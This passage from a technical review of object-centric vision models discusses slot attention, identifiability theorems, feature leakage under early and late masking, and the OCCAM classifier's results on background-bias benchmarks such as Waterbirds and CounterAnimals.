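SPOT with a fixed number of slots beat both selection methods, so the rest of the training method matters at least as much as the slot count. Merging improved SPOT by 2.2 points on MOVi-C and 1.3 on MOVi-E, though the second gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. On MOVi-E, merging also raised one model's FG-ARI from 32.2 to 64.1, which Chatzisavvas and colleagues cite as a further reason to distrust FG-ARI.

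Splitting an object across slots makes it harder to remove a misleading object by deleting its slot. Chatzisavvas and colleagues tried editing CLEVRTex scenes this way with SlotDiffusion, a slot model with a diffusion decoder. Deleting one slot often left part of the object in the picture, because other slots also encoded it. Swapping the backgrounds of two scenes left elements of both. Merging slots made these edits cleaner. It also raised the accuracy of a small classifier that named the object in each slot on PASCAL VOC from 80.5% to 83.0%.

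### A preference for compact regions

A slot can also claim patches scattered across the whole image, because slot attention has only a weak tendency to form connected regions. Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Spotlight Attention*, strengthened this tendency by adding a bias to each match between a patch and a slot before the softmax. For every image, the model adjusts the biases by gradient descent to reduce a penalty on slots that are spread out and close together:

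$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distinct}} = \sum_{k<l} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert m_k - m_l\rVert^2}{v_k + v_l}\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the average position of slot $k$'s attention, and $v_k$ measures how widely the attention spreads around that position. A second penalty keeps the biases small.

This locality prior made the original slot attention model less sensitive to the number of slots. On CLEVRTex, it raised FG-ARI from 62 to 71 with 11 slots and from 45 to 65 with seven, so the model with the prior and seven slots scored at least as high as the original with 11. The prior also improved DINOSAUR's masks, raising mBO from 38.0 to 41.5 on MOVi-C and from 33.5 to 35.9 on MOVi-E.

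However, most backgrounds are not compact regions. If a bird sits in the middle of a lake, the ideal slots for the bird and the lake have nearly the same average position. The penalty for that pair is then close to its maximum of 1, however well the slots separate the bird from the lake. The prior could therefore encourage a model to divide the lake among several slots. Chakravarthy and colleagues did not report this problem, and in their CLEVRTex examples the slots without objects represented the background better than before. But they did not test whether one slot held the whole background.

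The prior also makes the slots less interchangeable, because the model learns starting values for the biases that assign each slot to a default part of the image. A slot can still move to another part.

### What the theorems guarantee

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* that, under certain conditions, a model must learn one object per slot. They assume that an unknown process $f$ generates each image from a list of true object descriptions $z_1,\dots,z_K$, with $M$ numbers per object. The model has to recover these descriptions from images alone. It succeeds if each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true description, a property called slot identifiability. The slot may encode the object differently from the true description, but it must contain everything about that object and nothing about any other.

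The proof makes two assumptions about how the images arise. The first, compositionality, means that each pixel depends on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when the description of object $k$ changes slightly, then

$$I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \varnothing \quad \text{for } k \neq j.$$

The other assumption, irreducibility, prevents two separate things from counting as one object. Take a ball described by four numbers, for its size, colour and two coordinates. Its upper and lower halves both depend on all four, so describing the halves separately would take eight numbers, while four are enough for the whole ball. Two separate balls really do need eight. Brady and colleagues express this with the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change. However one divides an object's pixels into groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,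 it must hold that

$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

The theorem also requires that the model's encoder lose no information and that its decoder let each pixel depend on only one slot. It then holds because a slot that stores one whole object has no room for part of another. Suppose there are two balls and two slots with four numbers each, and one slot draws all of the first ball plus a piece of the second. The first ball already takes up all four numbers, so some of the information about the piece would have to come from the other slot. The piece's pixels would then depend on two slots, which the decoder doesn't allow.

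The theorem allows any correlation between the objects' properties, as long as every combination can occur. This is encouraging for data like the usual Waterbirds training set, where the bird and the background are strongly but not perfectly correlated. In the 100% version, some combinations never occur, so the theorem does not apply. A follow-up, *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), extends the guarantee to training data that include every state of each object but only some of the combinations. The model needs further constraints to work on the missing combinations as well.

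Real images and real models break several of the conditions, as Brady and colleagues acknowledge. A pixel in a bird's reflection depends on both the bird and the water, and pixels along the edge of an object that hides another depend on both objects. Ordinary slot models also don't explicitly train their decoders to be compositional. The researchers measured violations with a quantity that is zero only if every pixel depends on at most one slot:

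$$C_{\text{comp}} = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert$$

Here $n$ runs over the pixels, and $f$ is the decoder whose violations $C_{\text{comp}}$ measures. In 180 small networks trained on artificial vectors, low reconstruction error together with low $C_{\text{comp}}$ led to well-separated slots, as the theorem predicts. Training on images also reduced $C_{\text{comp}}$ somewhat in slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder, even though their objectives did not include it. Adding it to the objective of a large model would require a lot of computation, because it consists of derivatives that training would have to differentiate again.

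The most important mismatch is slot size. The theorem requires a slot to have exactly as many numbers as the true description, but slot models usually have many more. With 64 numbers instead of four, a slot has room for the first ball and part of the second, so the proof no longer works.

*LinSlot* (2026) proves that the properties inside one slot, such as colour and shape, can be recovered up to their order, scale and starting point if the slot is a sum of contributions from the separate properties plus noise. The proof doesn't show that slots separate objects. It also assumes that the properties are statistically independent, which they aren't when colour varies with the class.

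### Slots against trained segmenters

Segmentation models can also produce object masks, which they learn to do from examples with masks. Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), on the MOVi datasets, without training either segmentation model on them. The slot models included FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also fine-tunes its encoder.

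| Method | Learned from masks | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | no | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | no | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | no | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | yes | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | yes | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, the best slot model in the table had an mBO of 29.9, compared with 63.8 for HQES and 69.7 for SAM. The table probably makes slots look somewhat worse than they are, because the slot models learned to reconstruct features or images mainly on COCO. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, CODA reached 43.4 on MOVi-E, still about 20 points below HQES.

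Defenders of slots can reply that the comparison is unequal. HQES learned from about 151,000 images with human-drawn masks, and SAM from 11 million images whose masks also derive from human annotation. Slot models have to find objects without any masks to learn from, and the result is weak evidence about whether slot attention is a good method for that harder task.

Slot models that divide photographs well also rely on outside help, in the form of frozen encoders trained on millions of images. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) argue in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that no model has yet learned from scratch both to divide natural images into objects and to represent those objects well.

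Rubinstein and colleagues see no reason to insist on learning without labels. They point out that even infants, whose learning often serves as the model for this research, have cues such as motion and depth that a single photograph lacks. Someone who wants a bird classifier to ignore the water needs an accurate mask, and it hardly matters whether slots or a segmenter produced it. Slots are easier to justify in domains where few hand-drawn masks exist and existing segmenters work poorly.

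### How a clean mask can hide mixed content

A slot can have an accurate mask and still include information from outside it. One reason is that slots take small shares of many patches. Suppose a bird covers 30 of 196 patches, and its slot takes a share of 0.9 of each, plus 0.05 of each of the 166 background patches. Assigning every patch to the slot with the largest share would give a perfect mask. But the bird contributes $30 \times 0.9 = 27$ to the slot's total attention and the background contributes $166 \times 0.05 = 8.3$, so almost a quarter of the slot's weighted mean comes from the background.

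Sharper attention would fix this, but not the other problem, which is that patch vectors have already exchanged information inside the encoder. Let the vector of patch $i$ on the bird be $b_i + c$, where $b_i$ describes that piece of the bird and $c$ is information about the lake that self-attention has copied to every patch. If the slot averages the $n$ bird patches and nothing else, it gets

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i + c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i + c.$$

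Averaging preserves the lake's full contribution and may even make it easier to read, because details that differ from patch to patch partly cancel while $c$ does not. This is an example of leakage, where information about one region appears in the vector meant to describe another.

Slot attention could learn to remove $c$, since it transforms the patch vectors before averaging them, but training by feature reconstruction discourages this. A decoder that handles one slot at a time has to rebuild the vectors of the bird patches, including $c$, from the bird's slot, so it reconstructs them more accurately if the slot keeps some information about the lake.

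Geusen and Konukoglu attribute this mixing of information to the way encoders are trained. Many are trained to produce similar vectors for different crops of one image. If one crop shows a horse and the other mostly shows the field around it, the encoder can make their vectors similar by recording the whole scene in every patch.

### Early and late masking

Whether leakage can occur depends on when a model applies the mask. Early masking cuts the region out before the image is encoded, so the encoder never sees the rest. Late masking encodes the whole image and then pools only the features inside the mask. Let $x$ be the image, $m$ the mask, $m'$ the same mask reduced to the patch grid, $h$ the encoder and $g$ the pooling and classification step. The two options are

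$$y_{\text{early}} = g\big(h(x \odot m)\big), \qquad y_{\text{late}} = g\big(h(x) \odot m'\big).$$

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) gives the second formula and describes late masking as a way to learn from foreground features alone. That description is correct only if the foreground patches contain no background information. Slot attention is a soft, learned form of late masking, so it depends on the same assumption.

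With early masking, the encoder still processes any water the mask includes around the bird. The mask must also be available before the final encoding, so a model that finds its own masks needs two passes.

### When the wrong part gives the right answer

The same group later tested how much information late masking lets through. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked at parts of a single object, such as a bird's head and wing. If a vector for the wing describes only the wing, it should predict the colour of the bill poorly.

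They used a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds, with labels for 312 attributes that each belong to a body part. A part-discovery model divided each bird into regions. For each region, the researchers pooled the features inside it and trained a linear classifier to predict all the attributes. They then calculated part specificity, the advantage of the right regions over the wrong ones:

$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k\in \mathcal{K}_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k\in \mathcal{K}_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k$$

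Here $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ is the set of regions that match body part $g$, $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ is the set of all other regions, and $\text{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision with which region $k$ predicts the attributes of part $g$. The final score averages over the body parts. A score near zero means that the other regions predict a part's attributes almost as well as the matching regions do.

With DINOv3 and late masking, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features from the head did, and vice versa. Across all parts, the correct regions had an advantage of only 0.019.

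A low score doesn't prove leakage, because a bird's wing may really indicate the colour of its head. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with early masking, which blocks all attention between parts in every layer of the encoder. Whatever the wing still predicts about the head must then come from real correlations between the two. They also ran the test on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as smiling or wearing a hat. The training of the last four encoders in the table encourages patch vectors to stay local, and two of these encoders could not be tested straightforwardly with early masking.

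| Encoder | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
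| SelfPatch | 0.047 | not tested | 0.056 | not tested |
| SAM | 0.017 | not tested | 0.094 | not tested |

Early masking raised part specificity for every encoder that allowed the comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and 4 to 15 on faces. The face results are the stronger evidence of leakage. On birds, the correct part had an advantage of at most 0.070 even when no leakage was possible, so real correlations in plumage explain much of the near-tie between head and wing. On faces, the correct part was far more informative once the researchers isolated it, and late masking hid most of that difference. Training for locality helped only a little.

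The effect was smaller on chest X-rays. The researchers checked how often the region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped at all with the area radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on such images, the two overlapped in 53% of cases with late masking and 62% with early masking.

### Encoding in two stages

Aniraj and colleagues then built early masking into a model that finds the parts itself. The first stage encodes the whole image and proposes a mask for each part. The second stage encodes the parts again, with attention confined to the patches inside each mask, and predicts the attributes. Hard masks prevent leakage but make it difficult to use the second stage's errors to improve the first stage's masks. The best version therefore used hard masks to compute its predictions and soft masks to compute the training signal.

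Compared with a single stage, this version raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. The masks' ARI against labelled body parts also rose, from 50.3 to 73.9 on birds and from 49.5 to 97.5 on faces. Aniraj and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If features from one corner of a wing describe the whole wing, a mask covering only that corner is enough. When the model can use only what lies inside the mask, the mask has to cover the whole wing. Leakage can therefore make masks worse, so the first two premises are not independent.

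Soft masks gave mixed results when the second stage also used them for its predictions. On chest X-rays, the most predictive region overlapped with the radiologists' marks in only 28% of cases, compared with 58% for a single stage and 76% for the best version. On faces, soft masks had the same part specificity as the best version. The X-ray result is a reason for caution about slot attention, whose shares are also soft, but it does not prove that slots fail in the same way.

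The two-stage model needs roughly twice as much computation as a single stage.

### Leakage in slot vectors

Aniraj and colleagues tested pooled features of parts, not slots, and they measured leakage within an object rather than from its background. Their results show that the patch vectors that slot models start from can carry information from far beyond their own location, but not how much of that information ends up in a slot.

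Brady and colleagues tested slot vectors directly. They trained slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on 90,000 images with two to four flat shapes. Each shape had five properties, while each slot had 16 numbers. The researchers then trained networks to predict the objects' properties from the slots. Let $S_1$ be the score for predicting the object that best matches a slot, and $S_2$ the score for the second-best match. Their measure of separation is

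$$S = S_1 - S_2,$$

with a correction for matches that would arise by chance. For perfectly separate slots, the corrected $S_2$ would be zero.

The second-best score was above zero for all three kinds of model, even for those whose slots described their own objects well. The objects' properties were independent of one another, so the networks could not have inferred one object's properties from another's. Brady and colleagues suspect that the slots store information about other objects in their spare dimensions and that the decoder ignores it, which would leave the masks unaffected. This would fit Papa and colleagues' finding that slot size made no significant difference to how well a model separated objects. The second-best score was also only weakly related to reconstruction error and $C_{\text{comp}}$, which suggests that reducing leakage requires smaller slots as well as better training.

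The images were simple, and the slot attention model had a small convolutional encoder, which mixes information over much shorter distances than a large transformer does. Slots built on DINO features would probably leak more, but this experiment did not test them.

Nguyen and colleagues provide indirect evidence about larger models. They used diffusion-based slot models to generate an image from a single slot. Stable-LSD, an earlier model, could rebuild a scene from all its slots but could not produce a recognizable object from just one. They call this slot entanglement, meaning that a slot contains features of several objects or only fragments of one.

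Mixing slots from different images also suggests that slots don't each hold one object and nothing else. Nguyen and colleagues replaced a scene's own slots with random mixtures from several COCO images and measured image quality with FID, the usual metric, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. FID rose from 35.5 to 167.2 for Stable-LSD, from 10.9 to 40.6 for SlotAdapt and from 10.7 to 31.0 for CODA. If every slot described one object independently of the others, exchanging slots should do less damage. Some of the increase must have other causes, though, since a random mixture can contain two skies or no background at all.

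CODA's main remedy is to give the decoder 77 additional vectors, called registers. The decoder's attention to the slots must add up to one at every location, even where no slot is a good match. Without registers, the surplus attention goes to object slots that have little to do with that location, and training then adapts those slots to the location. Registers absorb the surplus. They are the same for every image, so they can't store the lake itself, but they make training less likely to adapt the bird's slot to it. CODA also learns to reject sets of slots in which half the slots come from another image.

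With these changes, single slots produced recognizable objects. A small network could also name an object's category from its slot in 74.1% of cases on MOVi-C, compared with 46.1% for an earlier diffusion-based model. This test measures how well a slot describes its object, but not whether the slot also describes the background.

Geusen and Konukoglu address leakage in the encoder instead. They train it on COCO with given masks and paste objects from one image into another, so that two views of a horse share only the horse. If the encoder records the surrounding field in the horse's patches, the two views become harder to match. A second training objective makes patches of the same object similar to one another and different from those of neighbouring objects, including other horses.

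They compared this encoder with one trained on the same photographs by matching whole images. When they clustered patch vectors into objects on ADE20k, a varied set of scenes, the new encoder scored an FG-ARI of 0.423, compared with 0.298 for the whole-image encoder and 0.354 for DINOv3, even though DINOv3 had trained on more than ten thousand times as many images. On ImageNet classification, the new encoder reached 57.4%, far below DINOv3's 79.0%. None of these tests directly measured how much of the field remained in the horse's vector.

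## Classifying the object without its background

An encoder that sees the whole picture may copy information about the lake into the bird's patches. One remedy is to cut the bird out before encoding. Rubinstein and colleagues built an image classifier that does this, called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). It handles misleading backgrounds very well when it can use the true label to find the right region. When it has to find the region by itself, it loses much of this benefit, and on one benchmark it does worse than a classifier that sees the whole image.

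### From image to answer

OCCAM starts by dividing the image into masks. Rubinstein and colleagues took the masks from either the slot model FT-DINOSAUR, with five slots, or the segmentation model HQES, whose masks are more accurate. The program then discards masks that are tiny or badly fragmented, and any mask that covers at least six of eight points on the image's border (the corners and the midpoints of the sides). This last rule removes much of the obvious background, but not all of it. For example, if the sky covers the three points along the top and a lake covers the other five, both regions remain.

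For each remaining mask, the program paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the region, and enlarges the square to the original image size. CLIP encodes each crop separately, so ten regions take ten passes through the encoder. Because the program masks the image before CLIP encodes it (early masking), other regions can't affect the crop's vector.

The program then gives every cut-out a foreground score and keeps only the highest-scoring one. CLIP classifies this cut-out by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of X". For Waterbirds, each X is the name of a bird species, and the answer is land birds or sea birds, depending on which group the best-matching species belongs to.

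The foreground score comes in two versions. Let $a(x,m)$ be the cut-out that mask $m$ produces from image $x$, and let $p^y$ be the probability that CLIP assigns to the true class $y$. The two scores are

$$g_{\text{label}}(x,m) = p^{y}\big(a(x,m)\big), \qquad g_{\text{entropy}}(x,m) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} H\big[p_k(a(x,m))\big].$$

The first method picks the region that best matches the correct label. The second needs no label. It uses $M=5$ CLIP models, each trained on different data, to classify every region, then picks the region with the lowest average entropy $H$, meaning the most confident predictions.

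No part of OCCAM is trained on Waterbirds, so the shortcuts being tested are ones CLIP learned from captioned web images. The experiment tests whether masks can neutralize these shortcuts at inference. It does not test what a classifier would learn from confounded data.

### Results on five benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, the tests used four datasets:

- UrbanCars shows city cars and country cars on urban or rural backgrounds, each with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow.
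- ImageNet-9 has nine broad categories, and the subset used here pastes each object onto a background from another category.
- ImageNet-D consists of pictures from an image generator, here of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool.
- CounterAnimals contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, split into those with common backgrounds (polar bears on snow) and those with unusual ones (polar bears on dirt).

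The table gives the results, in percent, for CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Waterbirds and UrbanCars use worst-group accuracy, and ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-D use ordinary accuracy. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of CounterAnimals, so lower is better.

| Masks | Region chosen by | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | CounterAnimals gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
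| None (whole image) | – | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| Slots (FT-DINOSAUR) | Entropy | 83.8 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 13.1 |
| Slots (FT-DINOSAUR) | True label | 92.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 12.7 |
| HQES | Entropy | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 8.8 |
| HQES | True label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 8.5 |

With the true label, every kind of mask helps on every benchmark. Without it, slot masks raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.2 points, and both kinds of mask lower accuracy on ImageNet-9. The gains on UrbanCars and ImageNet-D are large even without the label, so isolating objects from their backgrounds can work in practice on some data.

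Slot masks were less useful with a smaller encoder. With CLIP's ResNet-50, they lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 from 81.1% to 80.6% even when the region was chosen using the true label, while HQES masks raised it to 85.6%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra channel while the image keeps its background. With HQES masks and the true label, it reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, up from 79.8% without a mask. This is lower than the score with grey cut-outs, which they attribute to the remaining influence of the background. Their explanation is plausible, but the cut-outs also enlarge the bird, which may help on its own.

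### Why the best scores are a ceiling

Label-aided selection uses the true label to choose among masks, so it can't be used to classify images whose labels are unknown. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as a way to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of choosing among them. But they use it throughout their comparison with published methods. On Waterbirds, for example, OCCAM with a ResNet-50 scores 92.5% and the best competitor scores 91.8%. The competitors did not see the test labels, so this lead does not show that OCCAM is the better classifier.

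Choosing by the true label can also inflate accuracy. Imagine a task with two classes and five regions per image, each of which independently points to the right class half the time, as if the model were guessing. The label-aided selector finds a region with the right answer unless all five are wrong, so its accuracy is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 96.9\%,$$

although the model recognizes nothing.

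Nothing this extreme happened on Waterbirds. With the dataset's true bird masks, worst-group accuracy was 96.7%, slightly above the 96.0% from label-aided selection. The selector chose a region other than the bird in only five of 100 randomly drawn images. That sample probably contained few birds from the smaller groups, since waterbirds on land make up only 11% of the test images, but the score with true masks is good evidence that classifying the bird alone can reach a worst-group accuracy of about 96%. UrbanCars has no such check, so its perfect score is harder to interpret.

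### Choosing the region without the label

Imprecise masks or choosing the wrong mask could limit OCCAM's accuracy. The factor table allows a rough comparison of these two problems. The first column below shows how many points accuracy drops when slot masks replace HQES masks, with the true label still used to choose the region. The other columns show the drop when entropy is used instead of the label.

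| Benchmark | Slot masks instead of HQES | Entropy instead of label, slot masks | Entropy instead of label, HQES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| UrbanCars | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-D | 10.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Errors in foreground selection, the step that decides which mask contains the labeled object, reduce classification accuracy more than poor masks do on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, ImageNet-D, mask quality matters more.

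Selecting the region with the lowest entropy fails when the model is more certain about the background than about the object. Suppose a landbird stands half hidden in front of a lake. CLIP gives the cut-out of the bird a 60% probability of being a landbird and the cut-out of the water a 90% probability of being a waterbird. The entropies are 0.67 for the bird and 0.33 for the water, so the selector picks the water and the answer is wrong. The label-aided selector compares the probability of the correct label, "landbird", which is 60% for the bird and 10% for the water, and picks the bird. Selecting by the confidence of a single model works even less well. On Waterbirds with HQES masks, it scored 78.6%, five points less than using no masks.

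In a separate test, the two selectors scored almost equally well. Using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often the region that best fitted the labelled object scored higher than some other region. A randomly chosen pair was ranked correctly 90.1% of the time with the label and 89.6% with ensemble entropy. But a selector has to rank the object above all its competitors. If there are four, and the comparisons are independent, selecting by entropy succeeds in only $0.896^4 \approx 64\%$ of images.

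The same calculation applies to label-aided selection, but its mistakes do much less harm. It selects a wrong region only when that region looks even more like the true class than the correct region does, so the final answer will usually still be right. ImageNet photographs are also an easy test, because their backgrounds seldom point to a different class.

### Other ways to find the object

CLIP offers another label-free rule, which is to keep the patches that best match a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, found that keeping the better-matching half of the patches lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 18.5%. Accuracy rose to 67.3% when they instead grouped the patch vectors into three clusters, treated the cluster with the lowest match as the bird, and blacked out the rest of the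 image.

They think this happens because scenery can match a class description better than the object itself does. Birds come in many shapes and poses, while the water around them looks much the same across pictures, so captions about birds may become associated with water. Information about the bird leaking into the water's patches could also contribute.

This kind of masking does not work on every dataset. On ImageNet-9, it cut worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 26.3%. Zawish and Davy therefore propose deciding whether to mask each dataset by checking whether the background matches the class description better than the object does. This check correctly predicted whether masking would help or hurt on seven of eight datasets. However, the researchers had used the same match to decide which cluster counted as the object, and they reversed the rule for face photographs, where they expected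 the misleading cue to be in the foreground. These choices may explain some of the check's success.

A better selector combines the classifier's confidence with a separate judgement of what looks like an object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, use a detector that draws boxes around objects of any kind and gives each box an "objectness" score $w_k$. If $p_k$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer for box $k$, the program chooses

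$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k\, w_k\, p_k.$$

With $w_k$, a confident prediction on a patch of water counts for little because water doesn't look like an object. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 88.5% on whole images to 92.1% on the selected boxes, without any labels at test time. Selecting by confidence alone was worse on every dataset tested. The Waterbirds gain is the most encouraging result for label-free selection, but it isn't directly comparable with OCCAM's scores because the classifier was trained on Waterbirds.

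An objectness score does not indicate which of several objects the label refers to. In UrbanCars, for example, a fire hydrant and the car both count as objects. The same limit applies to a module in *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025), which gives each slot a weight near one if it holds an object and near zero if it holds background. The module learns these weights from motion in unlabeled videos and is meant to find objects rather than classify images. Its training signal is also inconsistent, because a moving car counts as foreground while a parked one may count as background.

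*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) replaces the fixed selector with a learned one that combines evidence from all segments, and tests it on Waterbirds. A learned selector can adapt to the task, but if it is trained on confounded labels, it may learn to give more weight to background segments, such as a lake, than to the bird.

When all the classes are kinds of one thing, as in Waterbirds, the user can name that thing to find the object and leave the finer distinction to the classifier. Janouskova and colleagues prepared training images of dog breeds this way, prompting the detector with "dog" and keeping the best box. Using a segmenter to make the finer distinction works poorly. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used SAM 3, a version of the Segment Anything Model that accepts text, as a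 classifier by prompting it with the class names. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 38.0%.

Scores like this depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. For CLIP without masks or further training, Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds, Zawish and Davy report 50.8%, and Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6%. OCCAM's use of species names probably explains part of the difference.

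### Removing the background during training

A classifier that has learned to ignore backgrounds doesn't need to find the object at test time. Roder and Schweighofer train one by swapping backgrounds. They label the patches of a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds) as bird or background, then train a small network to do the same for the rest of the training set. A second network fills in the background where the birds were cut out. They then paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the class.

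When the Waterbirds training set was totally confounded, background swapping gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. The labelled patches supply the information that the class labels lack. Mask errors also do less damage than in OCCAM, because a wrong mask spoils one training example instead of determining an answer.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies the same idea in the encoder. A frozen teacher network encodes each object without any background, and a student network learns to produce the same vector when the object appears in many random settings.

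Neither method uses slots, and both would work with any source of good masks. Their drawback is that a classifier trained to ignore backgrounds can't use the background when it would help.

### Slot masks without slot vectors

OCCAM's results for "slots" provide little evidence about slots as a representation, because OCCAM uses only the outlines from FT-DINOSAUR, not its slot vectors. It cuts the pixels inside each outline from the original photograph and encodes them with CLIP. The Waterbirds results of 92.1% and 96.0% therefore compare two ways of drawing masks.

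The choice between classifying the slot vector and classifying the object's cut-out pixels matters because a slot with a perfect outline can still contain leakage from the rest of the image, or lack the fine detail needed to tell a gull from a crow, which CLIP can extract from the pixels. But when the outline is poor, the slot vector might work better than a ragged cut-out because it also draws on patches outside the outline.

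No published study appears to have classified the images in these five benchmarks directly from slot vectors. Arefin and colleagues report results on several of them, but they use slots to rebalance the training data. The nearest evidence is from question-answering tests by Singh and colleagues and Kapl and colleagues, where slots showed no sign of protecting against unusual backgrounds better than dense features do. A simple, direct test would be to train the same small classifier once on slots and once on the dense features they are computed from, using the usual Waterbirds training set, and compare worst-group accuracy.

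### A gap that remains without the background

CounterAnimals is meant to measure reliance on backgrounds by the gap between a model's accuracy on animals in usual and unusual places. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should close the gap. With HQES masks, the gap for CLIP fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, or to 8.8 when entropy was used to choose the region. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs with unusual backgrounds are harder for reasons other than the background, by perhaps 8 to 10 points. For some of the other CLIP models they tested, removing the background barely changed the gap.

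Janouskova and colleagues found the same pattern with boxes instead of masks. The gap fell from 15.6 to 11.5 points for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 9.5 to 7.9 for SigLIP2.

However, a remaining gap has several possible causes. Masks may be less accurate for an animal that blends into an unusual setting, which would leave more background in those cut-outs. Slot masks are less accurate overall and left a gap of 12.7 points, so perfect masks might leave a gap of less than 8.5. Rubinstein and colleagues also cite AlphaCLIP, whose gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, as an example of the gap that remains once the background is gone. But AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input, so this result is weak evidence of how hard the animals are to classify.

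The background may matter even less than the drop to 8.5 points implies, because cutting out an animal also enlarges it. For ConvNeXt, cropping every picture to its centre, without trying to find the animal, reduced the gap from 15.6 to 13.0 points. A centre crop also removes some background, so the effects of enlarging the animal and removing the background are hard to separate.

Independent evidence supports the view that the images differ in difficulty. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, point out that CounterAnimals was split according to CLIP's accuracy, which could easily put harder photographs in one half. To find the cause of each error, they grouped an image's patches into clusters, blocked CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time, and measured how much the match with the predicted class dropped. If the most important clusters lay mainly outside the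 animal, they attributed the error to the background.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of the others. The background drove 6.23% of the errors in the first set and 7.26% in the second, or 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each set. These errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This method may undercount the influence of backgrounds, since a savannah could make CLIP choose "cheetah" over "jaguar" even if it relied mostly on the animal's coat.

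Another experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that backgrounds do affect CLIP's accuracy. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings each. Accuracy was on average 24 points lower than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused some of the drop. The evidence against CounterAnimals therefore counts only against that benchmark, and a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is a poor measure of shortcut use unless the objects are otherwise the same.

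### Has segmentation replaced slots?

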